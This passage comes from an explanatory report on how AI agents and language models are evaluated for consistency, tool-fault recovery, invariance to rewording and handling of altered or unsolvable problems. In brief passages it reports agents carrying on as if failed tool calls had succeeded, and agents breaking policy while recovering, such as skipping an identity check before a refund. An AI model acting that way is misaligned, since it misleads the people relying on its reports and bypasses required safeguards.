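And if nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth never does, pass^8 is 90%.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, explains how to estimate pass^k from a fixed number of recorded runs. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent passes a task in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 54%. Using this figure as a forecast assumes that future attempts are independent and take place under the same conditions.

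*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran recent models eight times on each of its tasks:

| Model | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |

If Opus 5.5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 5%. Its successes were evidently concentrated on tasks it could do reliably. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the same average, but Kimi K3 did not complete any task all eight times.

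Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5%, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 47.5% of tasks, a measure called pass^20. For Kimi-K3, the average was 57.4% and pass^20 was 17.6%. The small model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks but on all 20 attempts for only 11%.

An agent can also get the same average score in two runs while passing different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer's screen controls, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both runs, but 17.3% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other.

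Unlike the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, pass^k gives an agent no credit for failing every time. But it depends entirely on how each run is scored. If Maya's agent skips the identity check in every run and the examiner looks only at the database, its pass^k can still be 100%. When Cao and colleagues counted only clean successes, GPT-5's pass^4 on retail tasks fell from 58% to 24%.

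### When tools fail

Tool errors cause a large share of agent failures. In Thinkingbox-Bench, an average of 80% of each model's failures mainly involved not recovering from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked.

Examiners can study recovery by causing faults on purpose. They delay a reply until the tool times out, rename its parameters, or return stale, incomplete or false data. Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect with a ratio, capped at 1:

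fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, which gives agents 400 tasks without faults and again with each of four kinds of fault. Each fault is either open, with an error message, or silent, with a normal-looking reply whose content is wrong, such as a negative stock count. It is also either temporary or permanent. If the fault is temporary, the agent should try again. If it is permanent, the agent should switch to another tool, or stop if there isn't one. The researchers ran the faulty tasks twice, the second time with a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover.

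| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Open, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Open, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Without the warning, Claude's fault robustness was 0.64 for open temporary faults and 0.07 for silent ones. The warning raised Gemini's success on silent temporary faults more than sixfold, so the model could detect many of them but usually didn't check for them unless warned. Zhu and colleagues describe this as too much trust in tool results, but that explains only part of the problem, since even the warned models did far worse with silent faults than with none.

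Telling an agent what went wrong isn't always enough. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a program that adds a note to a suspect tool result, using 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the note names the problem and the tools that could help, and it raised success across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%, so most attempts still failed.

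Agents may break rules when they try to recover from a problem. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), simple agents that tried to repair their calls after an interface changed had some success but also violated more policies. Evaluators who deliberately disrupt a run should therefore keep checking whether the agent follows the rules. For example, a refund agent that can't reach the identity service may skip the identity check.

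A low score under silent tool faults is evidence against an agent's rationality only if the agent had some way to notice the faults. If a tool wrongly reports that Maya's kettle cost £45 and nothing contradicts it, even a careful agent will refund £45. The fault rates in these tests are also often artificial. *Bench2Robust* (2026) corrupts up to 40% of tool calls and describes this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail.

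### What benchmark papers leave out

Readers need to know how a test was run to interpret an agent's score. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts from two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The reports had run the model inside different programs, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

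An audit of 12 well-known benchmark papers scored each paper's reporting as 0, 0.5 or 1 on five criteria: the exact version of the benchmark, the program and environment around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older static benchmarks, which pose fixed questions, averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and only one, AgentBench, gave a full breakdown of failures.

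Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent papers average lower partly because the point about the surrounding program doesn't apply to static benchmarks. Their scores don't support this, because excluding that point slightly lowers the agent papers' average, to 0.36.

The audit measures disclosure, not quality, and it covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks but leaves out later reports of results. One auditor did the scoring, and the researchers think a second auditor might change two or three scores. Changing three scores by half a point each would shift the agent average by less than 0.04, or the static average by about 0.09, so the gap between the two averages would remain.

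## Changing the wording while the solution method stays the same

Running an agent repeatedly on an identically worded task measures how stable its results are. An examiner can also reword the task. If the new version requires the same solution method, a rational agent should do as well on it as on the original.

Under the principle of invariance, described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a person's preferences should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions they hear. A patient who would accept an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it should also accept it when told that 10 in 100 die. Jiang and colleagues built this principle into two of their four conditions of rationality: consistency across equivalent forms and invariance from irrelevant context. They also apply it across media, so an agent should reach the same decision from a photograph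 of a timetable as from a typed copy.

### Kinds of change

The problem about Ana, who buys four £3 pens with a £20 note, can illustrate the usual changes:

| Change | New version | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Ben buys the pens | £8 |
| Paraphrase | "Ana hands over £20 for four pens at £3 apiece" | £8 |
| Language | The same problem in German | £8 |
| Order | The note comes before the price, or £8 moves from option A to option C | £8 |
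| Irrelevant sentence | "Two of the pens are blue" | £8 |
| Fresh numbers | Six pens at £4 each, and a £50 note | £26 |

Only fresh numbers change the answer, so a remembered "£8" no longer helps. The method is still to multiply and then subtract.

The layout of a question can affect accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which changes such as a different separator or label style shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

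### Checking that a variant is fair

A faulty variant can make a careful agent look irrational. If a program picks new numbers for Ana's problem at random, the pens may come to £28 when Ana has only a £20 note. A translator may write "3.500" in a German version, where it means 3,500. A sentence meant to be irrelevant may say that Ana returned two pens, which changes the answer.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes several precautions against such faults. The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They listed the permitted values for each blank and added conditions, such as divisibility, so that the answer would be a whole number. Automatic checks confirmed that no original value remained in the template and that the original values met all the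 conditions and gave the original answer. The researchers then read ten generated questions per template. After testing the models, they also reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

These checks catch broken questions, but a sound question can still be harder than the original. Larger numbers are an obvious risk. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, measure the load of numbers in a question by adding up their logarithms:

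γ = Σ log<sub>10</sub>(*n*)

The sum covers every whole number that the question gives in digits. Ana's original problem contains 3 and 20, so γ = 0.48 + 1.30 = 1.78. The version with £4 pens and a £50 note has γ = 0.60 + 1.70 = 2.30. The measure is crude because it leaves out fractions and numbers in words, and does not account for whether a subtraction involves borrowing. But an examiner can use it to compare the two sets of questions before blaming a fall in accuracy on poor reasoning.

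### The Linda problem and the token-bias test

Before their survey, several of the same researchers built a statistical test for token bias, which they described in *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They based most of the test on the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and that she studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judge whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

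People tend to choose the second option, but it can't be more probable than the first. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 in 100 can be feminist bank tellers. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

The test has five stages. First, the researchers generated new problems by taking material from job statistics, everyday stories, news reports, lists of diseases and symptoms, and lists of celebrities, and having GPT-4 fill in the rest. In one problem, Michelle is hungry and finds her fridge empty. The options are that she buys food, or that she buys food for a reason GPT-4 supplies. The second option can't be more likely than the first, however good the reason. A model may have been trained on this type of problem, but it is unlikely to have been trained on this one.

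Second, the researchers make a matched pair by changing selected words. In one example, Kai is a community leader who cares about his cultural heritage. The longer option says that he works in law enforcement and belongs to cultural preservation groups. In the variant, the longer option says that he works in law enforcement and is learning the ukulele. The shorter option is correct in both versions, but learning the ukulele doesn't fit Kai's description, so the longer option should be less tempting in the variant.

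Third, they give both versions to the same model and count the results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | *n*<sub>11</sub> | *n*<sub>12</sub> |
| **Original wrong** | *n*<sub>21</sub> | *n*<sub>22</sub> |

Fourth, they apply McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, those in which the model got one version right and the other wrong. If the change has no systematic effect, a discordant pair is equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

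*z* = (*n*<sub>21</sub> − *n*<sub>12</sub>) / √(*n*<sub>21</sub> + *n*<sub>12</sub>)

With more than about ten discordant pairs, chance alone would produce a *z* above 1.64 less than 5% of the time. With fewer pairs, the researchers calculate the exact probability from the coin-toss model.

On 400 pairs of conjunction problems like Kai's, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o was right only on the original in 5 pairs and right only on the variant in 360. So

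*z* = (360 − 5) / √365 = 355 / 19.1 ≈ 18.6

Chance can't explain the difference in GPT-4o's accuracy between the originals and the variants. Only 35 of the 400 pairs had the same result on both versions, so GPT-4o got at most 40 of the originals right (10%) and at least 360 of the variants (90%).

The result depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Right only on original | Right only on variant | *z* |
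|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 | 360 | 18.6 |
| No examples, "think step by step" | 3 | 281 | 16.5 |
| One example | 0 | 33 | 5.7 |
| One example, step by step | 8 | 101 | 8.9 |
| Three examples | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Three examples, step by step | 3 | 72 | 8.0 |

With three worked examples, GPT-4o got almost everything right, which left only one discordant pair (one version right, the other wrong). One pair is too few to show whether the model has token bias under that prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step brought token bias back, so written reasoning made its answers less consistent here.

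The fifth stage corrects for the number of tests. Nine models with six prompts each make 54 tests. At the 5% level, two or three of them would give a false alarm even if wording never mattered. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. The researchers sort the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the *k*th with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. They find the largest *k* that passes and reject the null hypothesis for that test and every test before it.

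Suppose five tests give *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20. The corresponding limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Only the first three results pass. Without the correction, 0.045 would also have counted as significant.

### Six hypotheses

Jiang and colleagues tested six hypotheses about how a genuine reasoner would behave. Four used conjunction problems. The fourth and fifth hypotheses used faulty syllogisms such as "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly." (The flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips.) The table gives the number of tests in which the change had a significant effect after correction:

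| Change | Predicted effect | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace a tempting detail with an irrelevant one | Better | 51 of 54 |
| 2. Replace Linda with "Bob" in the worked example | Worse | 16 of 18 |
| 3. Replace a celebrity with an ordinary name | Better | 19 of 54 |
| 4. Replace "all" and "some" with equivalents | Worse | 23 of 54 |
| 5. Attribute the premises to respected institutions | Either | 36 of 54 |
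| 6. Add a hint about the fallacy | Better | 36 of 36 |

The evidence is much stronger for some hypotheses than for others. The paper's text reports that celebrity names misled the models in every test, but its full results show a significant effect in only about a third of the tests. The third hypothesis also covered a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses. GPT-4 and Claude solved it more often when it was about horses than when it was about other animals, such as bunnies.

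In the fifth result, adding names such as Bloomberg and MIT made models significantly worse in 16 tests and significantly better in 20. It hurt GPT-4o and helped Claude 3 Sonnet under every prompt. Since all the generated syllogisms are invalid, the right answer is always "no", and any phrase that makes a model answer "no" more often will raise its score, whether or not the model reasons correctly. Including some valid syllogisms would have distinguished correct reasoning from a tendency to answer "no".

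### What a positive result shows

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these models rely mainly on superficial patterns, and state in their subtitle that models "are not yet genuine reasoners". The statistics show only that the wording has a systematic effect, because the null hypothesis of McNemar's test is that the model is equally accurate on both versions. Rejecting it doesn't show that the model never reasons. If a model were right only on the original in 200 of 10,000 pairs and only on the variant in 100, *z* would be −5.8. That would be overwhelming evidence of an effect, but the accuracies would differ by one percentage point and could both be above 95%. GPT-4o's 5 against 360 is a serious failure because the gap is so large.

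A model can also pass the test without being consistent. If rewording turns 100 wrong answers right and 100 right answers wrong, *z* is 0 even though 200 results changed. A model that guesses at random will usually pass too. For invariance, the total number of discordant pairs matters more than the balance between gains and losses. An examiner can estimate how many discordant pairs to expect by chance by giving the model the original questions twice.

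The six changes also differ in how relevant they are to solving the problem. A hint that explains the conjunction fallacy, for example, gives the model information that would help a good student too.

The Linda-to-Bob change is even harder to interpret, because it alters much more than a name. Bob's biography is about cycling and the environment, and his job at a renewable energy company fits it, whereas Linda's job at the bank doesn't fit hers. The wording of the question also changes from "more probable" to "more possible", and the options are reversed, so the right answer moves from first to second.

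The order of the answer options alone could produce this result. In the researchers' templates, the right answer comes first in four of the five kinds of test question. Unless they shuffled the options later, a model that copied the position of the answer from the worked example would do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, regardless of the names. A cleaner test would change only the name, from "Linda" to "Bob", and the pronouns.

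Researchers have also long disputed whether the Linda problem exposes an error in people's reasoning. Critics such as the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "well supported" in ordinary speech. A reader may also take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, because the other option says she is both. Under either reading, it is sensible to choose the longer option. Language models learn from what people write, so they may interpret the question the same way.

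The hint results fit this explanation. When a short hint identified the problem as a conjunction fallacy, GPT-4o corrected 262 answers and changed 8 from right to wrong. It could apparently apply the rule once the hint made clear that the question was about probability in the strict sense. But it may instead have learned that the shorter option is always correct in Linda problems. To distinguish these explanations, an examiner could ask how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers.

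### New names and numbers in school mathematics

GSM-Symbolic is the best-known test of this kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each of their 100 questions and gave them to 25 models from 2024 or earlier. In another set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

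| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had little effect on average scores. Changing the numbers lowered them more, and adding irrelevant clauses lowered them far more. Showing the stronger models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, didn't restore their accuracy. The researchers suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

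The small changes in the middle column led to a dispute about statistical significance. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected that the original 100 questions are also a sample. Phi-3-mini's score of 85% on those questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a fall of 4.3 points is unremarkable. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant on the critics' assumptions.

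They reject the assumptions, however. The critics treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. By that standard, Phi-3-mini's scores on different sets of 100 questions should have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, and the observed figure was only 2.9. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a student who understands a question should solve it every time, whatever name is in it. They therefore want to know

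P(renamed version right | original right)

which should be 1 for an ideal reasoner. Gemma2-9B fell short of this. Theirs is the better question about invariance, but it calls for comparing matched pairs. A fall in average accuracy barely addresses it.

Długosz and colleagues reanalysed the test in 2026 by running 20 of the open models again. Their statistical model allows some questions to be harder than others and treats all versions of a question as related. Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly, which weakens the claim that every model was fragile. Still, 8 is well above the one false alarm expected from 20 tests at the 5% level. The analysis doesn't show that the other 12 models were invariant, because with only 100 original questions it could easily miss a real fall of a few points.

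The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals. For four of the eight models, the difference was no longer significant once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not to blame, because Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. But that small difference grows when a problem takes several calculations. With four, the model's chance of making no arithmetic errors would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%, which is 2.3 points of its total fall of 7.9.

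Changing the prompt helped to separate weak arithmetic from other weaknesses. When the models wrote a short Python program and a computer did the sums, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference. The small model phi-2 then did equally well on old and new questions, so its trouble was probably with arithmetic. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from training data. Jiang and colleagues point out that tools have a related advantage for agents, because a tool receives only the inputs that the agent passes to it. A calculator that receives 20 − 4 × 3 is unaffected by the colour of the pens, but the agent still has to leave that detail out of the sum.

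### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 repeat of the kiwi-style test. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. With all 945 questions included, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a drop similar to the original one.

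Many of the clauses turned out to be relevant, or at least ambiguous. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as irrelevant. On those 117, no model's accuracy fell by more than two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

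This suggests that models often use an extra detail because they assume, as people do in conversation, that it is there for a reason. But the filter may have made the test too easy. If a clause tends to confuse language models, a language model is also likely to label it ambiguous, and the filter then removes it from the test. A second auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so it is unclear which clauses count as ambiguous, although the falls in accuracy were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor. With 117 questions, a score of 95% also has a standard error of two points, so the test could have missed a small effect.

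Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every failure in the original study either. One question gives today's prices for school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks how much Liam should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off today's prices, which a careful reader would have no reason to do.

### Probability words and newer models

In the most detailed recent test, Hasan and colleagues wrote 14,320 yes-or-no questions about inferences involving words such as "probably", "might" and "must". The questions follow 13 patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. For example, if Savir is probably going to a party, it follows that he might be there but not that he is certain to be. The researchers varied the names, the event and the form of the question. They tested 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written reasoning turned off or set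 low where possible. The same models may do better with more written reasoning.

Many models tended to give the same answer, "yes" or "no", whatever the question. A model's score is therefore the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose right answer is "yes" and one on questions whose right answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 because its accuracy was 0.74 on the "yes" questions and 0.64 on the "no" questions. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.68.

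The choice of names had little effect on most models' accuracy. For 23 of the 29 models, replacing the letters X and Y with names from any of seven national groups changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points. The main exception, DeepSeek-R1 7B, lost between 13 and 34 points, mostly because it often failed to give a clear answer. Changing the event from a party to a meeting or a celebration changed accuracy by 3.4 points on average.

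The form of a negative question had a much larger effect. The researchers compared questions such as "Is it incorrect that Savir might be at the party?" with "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?":

| Model | Accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy with "not correct" or "not valid" | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18% → 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 24% → 85% |
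| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10% → 66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 24% → 58% |

The answer key treats the two forms as equivalent, but English speakers often don't. "Is it not correct that he might come?" usually invites agreement, and someone who replies "yes" probably means that he might come. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. A model that made the correct inference but read the question in the ordinary way would get these items wrong, so the gap is poor evidence of bad reasoning.

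On questions without negation, Gemma 4 31B accepted 98% of the valid inferences and rejected 98% of the invalid ones. The corresponding figures were 89% and 87% for Opus 4.7, and 99% and 65% for Sonnet 4.6. The weaker models did not improve in the same way. Only 10 of the 29 models were right more than half the time on both valid and invalid inferences, so negation can't account for most of the failures.

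Changing the content of one invalid inference made Sonnet much less likely to reject it. If Savir will probably come to a party and Ashwin will probably come too, it doesn't follow that both will probably come. If each has an independent 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come is only 36%. Sonnet rejected this inference 96% of the time. In the other version, Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, and the inference is that he will probably do both. Sonnet rejected this version only 56% of the time, and Qwen3 14B's rejection rate fell from 100% to 4%. Opus rejected both versions almost every time.

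The second version has the same logical form, but its content may supply a missing premise, which is that Savir has to attend the event to give his presentation there. The chance that he does both is then the same as the chance that he presents, and it is given that he will probably present. A model that answers "yes" may be ignoring the logic or using this ordinary fact about presentations.

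## Changing the problem so that a remembered solution fails

Suppose Ana buys four pens at £3 each and hands over £20. An agent that has memorised the answer, £8 change, passes any rewording test that leaves the answer the same. Changing the numbers would expose this agent, but not one that has memorised the method of multiplying and subtracting. That method fails if the shop gives a free fourth pen to anyone who buys three. The pens then cost £9 and Ana gets £11 change, but an agent that always multiplies and subtracts still answers £8.

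A rational agent should keep its answer when only the wording changes and revise it when the problem changes. Evaluators test the second ability with problems that look familiar but need a different method, follow different rules or have no answer.

### Small edits that call for a different method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version has a small edit that makes this method fail. Both have new answers.

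In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are picked at random to give a presentation, and the solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible trios, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit directly between the other two, which cuts the probability to a third of 1/12, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got the hard version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of those failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

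The table shows the accuracy of five of the 18 models:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

These models lost at most about six points on the simple versions but between 14 and 28 on the hard ones. Some of the drop on the hard versions was unavoidable, because the students wrote them to require more advanced mathematics.

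Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before asking the new question. This example helped nearly all the models with the simple versions. On the hard versions, it fixed 24% to 40% of the large closed models' errors, but the same models then failed other problems they had solved without it. Most models gained less than five points overall. Some reversals would occur in any second run, but this result suggests models often copied the example's method without checking that it still applied.

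### Familiar tasks under altered rules

An examiner can also keep the reasoning the same and change a rule that people usually take for granted. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave models 11 tasks of this kind, including adding numbers in base 9, working with a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

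Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8. To add 25 and 36, a solver first adds 5 and 6, which makes one nine and two units, so they write 2 and carry 1 to get 62. A solver who adds in base 10 instead gets 61.

A model might fail under an altered rule because it doesn't understand the rule. Wu and colleagues therefore checked understanding of each rule with a much simpler question, such as which number comes after 28 in base 9 (it is 30). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse under the altered rules than under the usual ones. Giving it sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but didn't close it.

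The models still beat chance on most of the altered tasks, so they had some general skill. They were also better at adding in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Familiarity explains this pattern better than difficulty does. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite.

Later studies found similar failures in newer models by changing the conditions of famous puzzles. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each variant with a new answer. The leading models solved nearly all the originals, but o3 solved only 59.7% of the variants and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%. The models often gave the original puzzle's solution instead.

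### Problems that no longer have an answer

If the question about Ana leaves out the price of a pen, nobody can work out her change. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort replies to such problems into five kinds. They also trained models with a reward for each kind:

| Reply | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "£8" | Invents a price without saying so | −1.0 |
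| "Assuming pens cost £3, £8" | States its assumption | −0.3 |
| "There isn't enough information" | Abstains | 0.3 |
| "£20 minus four times the price" | Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 |
| "How much does a pen cost?" | Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |

This ranking makes sense when a user is there to reply. For an agent that works alone overnight, a conditional answer may be more useful than a question.

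Tong and colleagues tested models on 274 expert-checked problems with a missing or altered premise, using GPT-5 to classify the replies. The small model Qwen3-8B initially scored 22.8 on this benchmark and 37.1% on AIME problems. Training that rewarded only right answers to complete problems raised its AIME accuracy to 64.6% but made it worse at recognizing when a problem had no answer, cutting its benchmark score to 8.7. When trained with the five rewards on a set in which about 30% of the problems lacked a premise, it scored 51.7 on the benchmark and 64.2% on AIME.

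Most of this improvement may come from learning to refuse, because a version trained simply to say "I don't know" scored 48.7. The benchmark also uses the same five categories as the training, which favours the model trained on them.

An agent that calls every problem unsolvable would do well on a test of only unsolvable problems. *AbstentionBench* (2025) guards against this in its mathematics and science questions by pairing each original with a version that has its context deleted. On 50 such pairs, an agent that always refuses or always answers could get 50 of the 100 versions right, but it would never get both versions of a pair right. Examiners should therefore give credit for a pair only when the agent gets both versions right.

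*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves and rewrites them in seven ways. Six of the rewrites keep the original answer. The seventh changes it by adding a premise that contradicts the rest, so the model should report that no solution exists. A success counts as robust if accuracy falls by no more than 10 percentage points on every kind of rewrite, and as spurious if it falls by at least 25 points on at least one. An agent that always repeated the old answer would pass the first six and fail the seventh, so its success would count as spurious.

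Flawed problems also occur naturally. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, includes 99 problems that reviewers had rejected because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. A model had to identify the flaw. With reasoning turned on, GLM-5 scored highest at 49.5%, followed by GPT-5 (43.1%), Gemini 3 Pro (41.4%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (26.6%). Gemini 3 Pro was worse than GLM-5 at spotting flaws even though it did better on the benchmark's hardest solvable problems (30.4% against 9.6%). The study predates the strongest current models.

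### Probability problems and disguised paradoxes

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, on 70 probability problems. Fifty were standard exercises from an Italian university textbook. The other 20 were counterintuitive, meaning that a quick, plausible line of thought tends to give the wrong answer. Each model was tested with and without written reasoning, and each of these 16 configurations tried every problem four times.

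Mean accuracy was 0.96 on the standard problems and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. Nine configurations scored above 0.99 on the standard set, but the best score on the counterintuitive set was 0.84, from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning generally helped on the counterintuitive problems, with Mistral Large 3 the one notable exception.

With a sample of only twenty problems, a single problem that every model fails lowers the mean by 0.05, and the standard error of the mean could be as high as 0.11. The gap of 0.37 is too large to be explained by chance, but small differences between models mean little.

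Ambiguous wording can also affect a model's score. *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), the companion paper, gives all 20 problems with their solutions. In one, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob "saw that one of the two plants was a petunia". The answer key gives 1/2 as the chance that both are petunias. This is right if Bob glimpsed one plant, but if he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the answer is 1/3. A model that read the sentence the second way would be marked wrong without making a mistake in probability.

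To test for token bias, the researchers compared the models' performance on well-known paradoxes with their performance on versions with the same structure but a different story. One variant of the Linda problem describes a dog called Hercules, whose owner's other dogs are all well behaved, and asks whether he is more likely to be a bad dog or a bad but well-groomed dog. The models were almost perfect on the classic versions, except for Simpson's paradox, but their performance fell by an average of more than 20% on the altered ones.

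This comparison uses even fewer problems. The researchers also left out a puzzle about two envelopes because the disguised version took more work than the original. They warn that some stronger models recognised the originals, so the results are only relative indicators of reasoning ability. Recognition could raise a model's score when the old solution still applies and lower it when the answer has changed.

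In a separate experiment, the researchers added a wrong suggestion to each counterintuitive problem. Accuracy fell by 11% on average when the suggestion was only a wrong answer, by 7% when it included a flawed argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when the flawed argument came from another model's failed attempt. Every configuration lost accuracy, and written reasoning gave no clear protection.

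### The Monty Hall problem with a golden sheep

One of the 20 problems changes the Monty Hall problem so that the correct answer is reversed. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and animals of no value are behind the other two. The player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal and offers the player the remaining door. The player should switch, because the first choice is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the remaining door.

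In Avena and colleagues' version of the Monty Hall problem, the animals are sheep, and the player wants one of them, the "golden sheep", instead of the car because the billionaire who lost it will pay a lot for it. The player can recognise the golden sheep, but the host can't tell it from the ordinary one. The host opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if both unchosen doors hide sheep, and the sheep turns out to be ordinary.

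The player's first door hides the golden sheep (*G*), the ordinary sheep (*O*) or the car (*C*), each with probability 1/3. Let *E* be the event that the host reveals the ordinary sheep. Then:

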